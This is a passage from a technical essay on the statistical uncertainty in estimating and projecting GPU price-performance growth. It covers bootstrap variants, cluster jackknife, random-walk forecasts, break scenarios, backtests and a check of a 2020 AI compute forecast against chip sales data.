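These intervals don't account for the uncertainty from choosing which GPUs to include. In Epoch AI's 2022 study, the estimates for GPUs used in AI research and for the best GPU each month both fall outside the 95% interval for all GPUs. The analysts gave a wider range than that interval in their conclusion, calling doubling times below two years or above three implausible.

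### Resampling blocks and generations

A bootstrap can preserve the dependence between neighbouring quarters by drawing them in runs. *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) describes a version of this for financial data, and it carries over to a trend line:

1. Fit the line and keep the residuals in order.
2. List every run of l consecutive residuals. These are the blocks.
3. Draw blocks at random, with repeats allowed, and lay them end to end until they fill the record.
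4. Add them to the fitted line, refit and store the slope.
5. Repeat a few thousand times.

With l = 1 this is the ordinary residual bootstrap. Longer blocks capture more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to draw from. *Limit Theory under Network Dependence and Nonstationarity* (2023) adds that block length has to grow with sample size, or the intervals won't reach their stated coverage however much data the analyst collects. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) uses circular blocks, which wrap from the end of the record to its beginning, so the first and last residuals are drawn as often as the others.

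Twelve quarters are too few for this or for a block bootstrap test for a break. Six-quarter blocks would cover most of the flat stretch before Blackwell, but only two fit in the data.

For data on individual chips, the natural unit is the generation. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for how much shared errors matter. If each group has M members and the correlation within groups is ρ, the true variance of the slope is larger than the textbook variance by a factor of

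1 + (M − 1) × ρ

(Strictly, ρ describes the errors multiplied by the regressor, here the date. For chips released at nearly the same time, this is close to the correlation of the errors themselves.)

Del Sozzo and colleagues list twelve NVIDIA microarchitectures. If their 68 priced chips were spread evenly over these, M would be 5.7. A correlation of 0.5 would then multiply the variance by 3.3 and widen the interval by 83%. The 68 chips would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

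One way to allow for this is the pairs cluster bootstrap, which draws whole generations instead of chips. With twelve generations, any given generation is missing from about 35% of the samples, which is a problem when a single generation marks the end of the series. The wild cluster bootstrap instead keeps every chip and its date, and flips the signs of all residuals in a generation together. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a version of it for most regressions with grouped data.

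The simplest is the jackknife. The analyst leaves out one generation at a time, refits, and calculates

SE² = ((G − 1) / G) × Σ (slope without generation g − full slope)²

where G is the number of generations. MacKinnon and colleagues report that this tends to be the most reliable of the three standard formulas they compare. It also shows which generation the estimate depends on.

Twelve groups are still very few. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the most common formula can be fairly reliable with 20 groups in very favourable cases, but unreliable even with 200 in bad ones, such as when a few groups are unusually large. Del Sozzo and colleagues list 82 model names, of which 30 are Ampere or Kepler and only one is Blackwell Ultra.

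### An interval for a break date

*A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* uses a bootstrap that also works for unevenly spaced data. The researchers fit a bent line with its break at the estimated date, then multiply each residual by a random number. Each multiplier equals γ times the previous one plus fresh noise, which tends to preserve the correlation between neighbouring residuals. They add the multiplied residuals to the bent line, search for the break again, and repeat. The spread of the resulting dates gives the interval for the break date.

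Their rule for γ is 0.1^(1/l), with l = 1.75 × n^(1/3) for a record of n dates. For twelve quarters, γ would be 0.56.

The intervals are somewhat too narrow. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true date between 80% and 94% of the time. The 80% figure came from samples of about 200 observations with correlated errors and changing variance, so intervals estimated from a dozen quarters of data would presumably contain the true date even less often.

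When the researchers calculate intervals for the slopes before and after the break, they hold the break date at its estimated value, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about the date. That uncertainty matters a lot in a short record. In the chip sales series, least squares gives recent growth of 97% a year from the last six quarters, 84% from the last five and 66% from the last four. The intervals would include this uncertainty if the researchers searched for the date again in every resample and stored the slope each time.

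### Scatter around a line, or a random walk

Every interval so far has assumed that the data scatter around a fixed line, straight or bent. Under that assumption, a quarter in which the series is above the line does not help predict where it will be in five years.

The alternative is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is log price-performance, μ is the average change per quarter and n is a random shock. Each quarter starts where the previous one ended, so shocks persist. If price-performance jumps 20% above expectations, the forecast for every later date rises by at least 20%.

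The estimate of μ is the average of the quarterly changes. When the analyst adds up the changes, all the values in between cancel, which leaves

μ = (last value − first value) / number of changes

This estimator gives 40% a year for the twelve quarters, but 48% if the period starts one quarter later, after the small dip in early 2023. It has no resistance to a bad price at either end. If the last value were ten times too large, the estimate would be 224% a year, twice what least squares gives with the same error.

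Each model explains part of the variation in chip price-performance. One overpriced chip doesn't make its successors worse, so the differences between individual products are better modeled as scatter around a trend line. But the gains from tensor cores carried over to NVIDIA's next generation, and a lasting rise in its margin would carry over too. The random walk is therefore probably more accurate for the average price-performance of a generation.

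The best evidence for the random walk comes from other technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 53 of them, from transistors to Japanese beer. From each of many past dates, they estimated the drift using the previous six years of data and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. On average, the random walk's forecasts were more accurate than those from a fitted trend line, especially over short horizons.

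They also derived how large the errors should be. With m past changes and a forecast τ steps ahead, the variance of the error is

K² × (τ + τ² / m)

where K is the standard deviation of a single change. The τ term comes from future shocks piling up. The τ² / m term comes from the error in the estimated drift, and it takes over once the forecast looks further ahead than the record looks back.

The real errors grew with the horizon as this formula predicts, but their squares were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to shocks that spill over into the following year. They added a parameter for this and chose a value of 0.63, which fit the errors well. Direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, so the chosen value partly corrects for error that the spillover doesn't explain. Farmer and Lafond also kept only technologies whose costs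 had clearly fallen over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known.

### When a break looks like a random walk

*The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that the standard tests can't reject a random walk when the data scatter around a trend with one break, even with unlimited data. Because the shift at the break never reverses, the data look like a random walk, in which all shocks last.

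Perron then tested 14 American economic series that earlier work had described as random walks, allowing for one break at the crash of 1929. He rejected the random walk for 11 of them. He also rejected it for postwar American output by allowing for a change of slope at the 1973 oil shock. On this view, only one or two shocks in the century had lasting effects.

The argument depends on treating the break dates as known. Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, estimated the break date from the same data and found less evidence against the random walk.

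For a forecaster, the two views differ mainly in how they treat future surprises. A broken trend gives a narrow forecast that is valid only if the trend doesn't break again. In a random walk there are no breaks, but shocks with lasting effects occur all the time. Twelve quarters of data are too few to tell which view is right. Farmer and Lafond considered most of their own series much too short for such tests, though many covered 15 or 20 years.

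### Intervals from the same twelve quarters

| Method | Growth per year | 90% interval | Assumption about the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's bootstrap | 49% | 36–66% | Scatter around a line, probably independent |
| Least squares, textbook formula | 49% | 36–64% | Independent, normal, equal variance |
| Sen's rank interval | 49–50% | 21–70% | Independent, same distribution |
| Random walk with drift | 40% | 14–73% | Independent, normal quarterly changes |
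| Random walk, correlated changes | 40% | −4% to 105% | Each change keeps 60% of the last one's deviation |

Sen's interval uses the 66 pairwise slopes between the twelve quarters. Dropping the 20 lowest and 20 highest leaves slopes from 21% to 70%. This interval has a confidence level of 91%, based on the exact distribution of the rank correlation. Dropping one more slope from each end would take the level below 90%.

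For the random walk, the eleven changes in log price-performance have a mean of 0.0846 and a standard deviation of 0.0957. Dividing the standard deviation by √11 gives a standard error of 0.0289. With ten degrees of freedom, the 90% interval extends 1.81 standard errors on either side of the mean, and multiplying by four converts the interval to an annual rate.

This interval is also too narrow, because successive changes have a correlation of about 0.6. Price-performance rose by 16% to 25% in each of four consecutive quarters as buyers moved to Blackwell. The last row allows for that correlation. It is rough, because eleven changes are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but it is the only interval in the table that contains the growth rates in both halves of the record, 7% and 97%.

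### Projecting five years ahead

A rate compounds, so modest differences become large ones. These are the factors by which price-performance would grow from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030:

| Assumed growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Five-year factor |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Least squares, first six quarters | 1.4 |
| 26% | Repeated median, all quarters | 3.2 |
| 49% | Least squares, all quarters | 7.3 |
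| 97% | Least squares, last six quarters | 30 |

Compounding the ends of Epoch AI's growth-rate interval over five years gives a 4.7- to 13-fold increase in price-performance. This range reflects uncertainty about the slope of a fixed trend line but assumes the trend won't change during those years, so it isn't a complete forecast interval.

Farmer and Lafond's formula includes future shocks. With 11 past changes and 20 quarters ahead, τ + τ² / m is 20 + 36, so the uncertain drift contributes almost two-thirds of the variance. The median forecast is 5.4 times, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 20. Adding their correction for shocks that carry over from one period to the next widens the range to 0.9 to 31. They fitted that correction to yearly data, so the wider range is only indicative for quarterly data.

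If the changes in the chip series were independent, its yearly noise would be about 0.19 in logarithms. Among the 53 technologies, one improving as fast as chips would typically have noise of about 0.28. Having only twelve quarters of data probably makes chips look more predictable than they are.

To allow for another break in the trend, the analyst needs to estimate its probability and a spread of growth rates after it. The microprocessor prices that Aizcorbe and colleagues studied had two breaks in 18 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years is about 43%.

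Suppose price-performance starts out growing 49% a year, and any break comes halfway through a five-year period and is equally likely to change the rate to 7% or 97%. The five-year growth factor then has a 57% chance of being 7.3, a 21% chance of being 3.2 and a 21% chance of being 15. The median is still 7.3, but there is about a one in five chance of ending up with less than half of that. A fuller version would draw the break date, the new growth rate and the starting rate at random, calculate the compound growth, and repeat this thousands of times.

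The analyst should report the resulting percentiles instead of an average. The four factors in the table average 10, which is higher than three of the four, because the fastest case dominates the average. Their midpoint on a log scale is 5.6.

Forecasters can also easily count breaks twice. Farmer and Lafond's records contain several clear breaks, so the correction they fitted to past forecast errors already accounts for breaks. Adding extra breaks makes sense in a fixed-trend forecast, or in a random walk whose noise was estimated from a calm period.

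### Backtesting

A backtest refits the model at past dates, using only the data up to each date, and compares its forecasts with what happened. The chip sales series barely allows this. The table shows forecasts for the last quarter of 2025, with 90% ranges that assume independent noise. The actual value was 2.32.

| Last quarter used | Fixed line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 1.05 (0.87–1.28) | 1.05 (0.75–1.47) |
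| Q4 2024 | 1.34 (1.04–1.72) | 1.56 (1.03–2.37) |
| Q2 2025 | 1.86 (1.32–2.63) | 2.32 (1.72–3.13) |

Both methods' forecasts from mid-2024 were far off, because the six flat quarters before then gave no sign of the surge. By the end of 2024, the random walk's range just included the outcome, but the line's range did not. In mid-2025, the fixed line forecast a fall because price-performance was already 1.96 and the line lagged behind it. The random walk's forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck.

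The three tests are not independent, because all the forecasts are for the same quarter. They also use today's sales estimates, whereas a strict backtest would use the figures available at the time. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with overlapping forecasts on a larger scale, so they simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same lengths as the real ones, ran the same forecasts on each, and checked whether the real errors were unusual compared with the simulated ones.

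Their backtests also favour long records over short windows for forecasting, at least for typical technologies. Errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, the longest they could test on a reasonable number of technologies.

Agreement between two forecasting methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can be wrong in the same way. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. When one was too high or too low, the other usually was too, and by a similar amount.

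According to Epoch AI's 2022 study, Ajeya Cotra assumed in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines that the effective computation a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years around 2025, or grow 32% a year. Cotra estimated a doubling time of three to four years for roughly 2008 to 2018, and so was assuming that progress would speed up.

Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of a 2.46-year doubling time is close to the forecast of 2.5 years but barely tests it, because the data ended in 2021 and mostly predated the forecast. The sales series provides a better test. A 2.5-year doubling time would have raised price-performance 2.1-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. It actually rose 2.5-fold, ending about 18% above the forecast level.

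Whether the forecast failed depends on the interval and the measure used. Measured growth of 32% lies just outside Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66%, but well inside both Sen's interval and the random walk's. Counting the GB300 at its 16-bit speed and leaving out Google's and Amazon's chips lowers measured growth to about 30%, slightly below Cotra's figure. The forecast was reasonable, but two and three-quarter years of data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

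### What to disclose

Someone who publishes a growth rate or a projection should give readers enough to rebuild the interval and to see what it leaves out:

- The model of the noise, and the unit of resampling: chip, quarter, block or generation.
- The number of generations in the data, next to the number of chips or quarters.
- Whether the interval is for the past growth rate or for a future value.
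- How the analyst chose any break date, and whether the interval allows for error in it.
- The starting level of the projection, and whether it is the latest value or a point on the fitted line. For the twelve quarters these differ by 8%.
- The assumed chance of a further break, even if it is zero.
- The results of a backtest, including the misses, or a statement that the record is too short for one.
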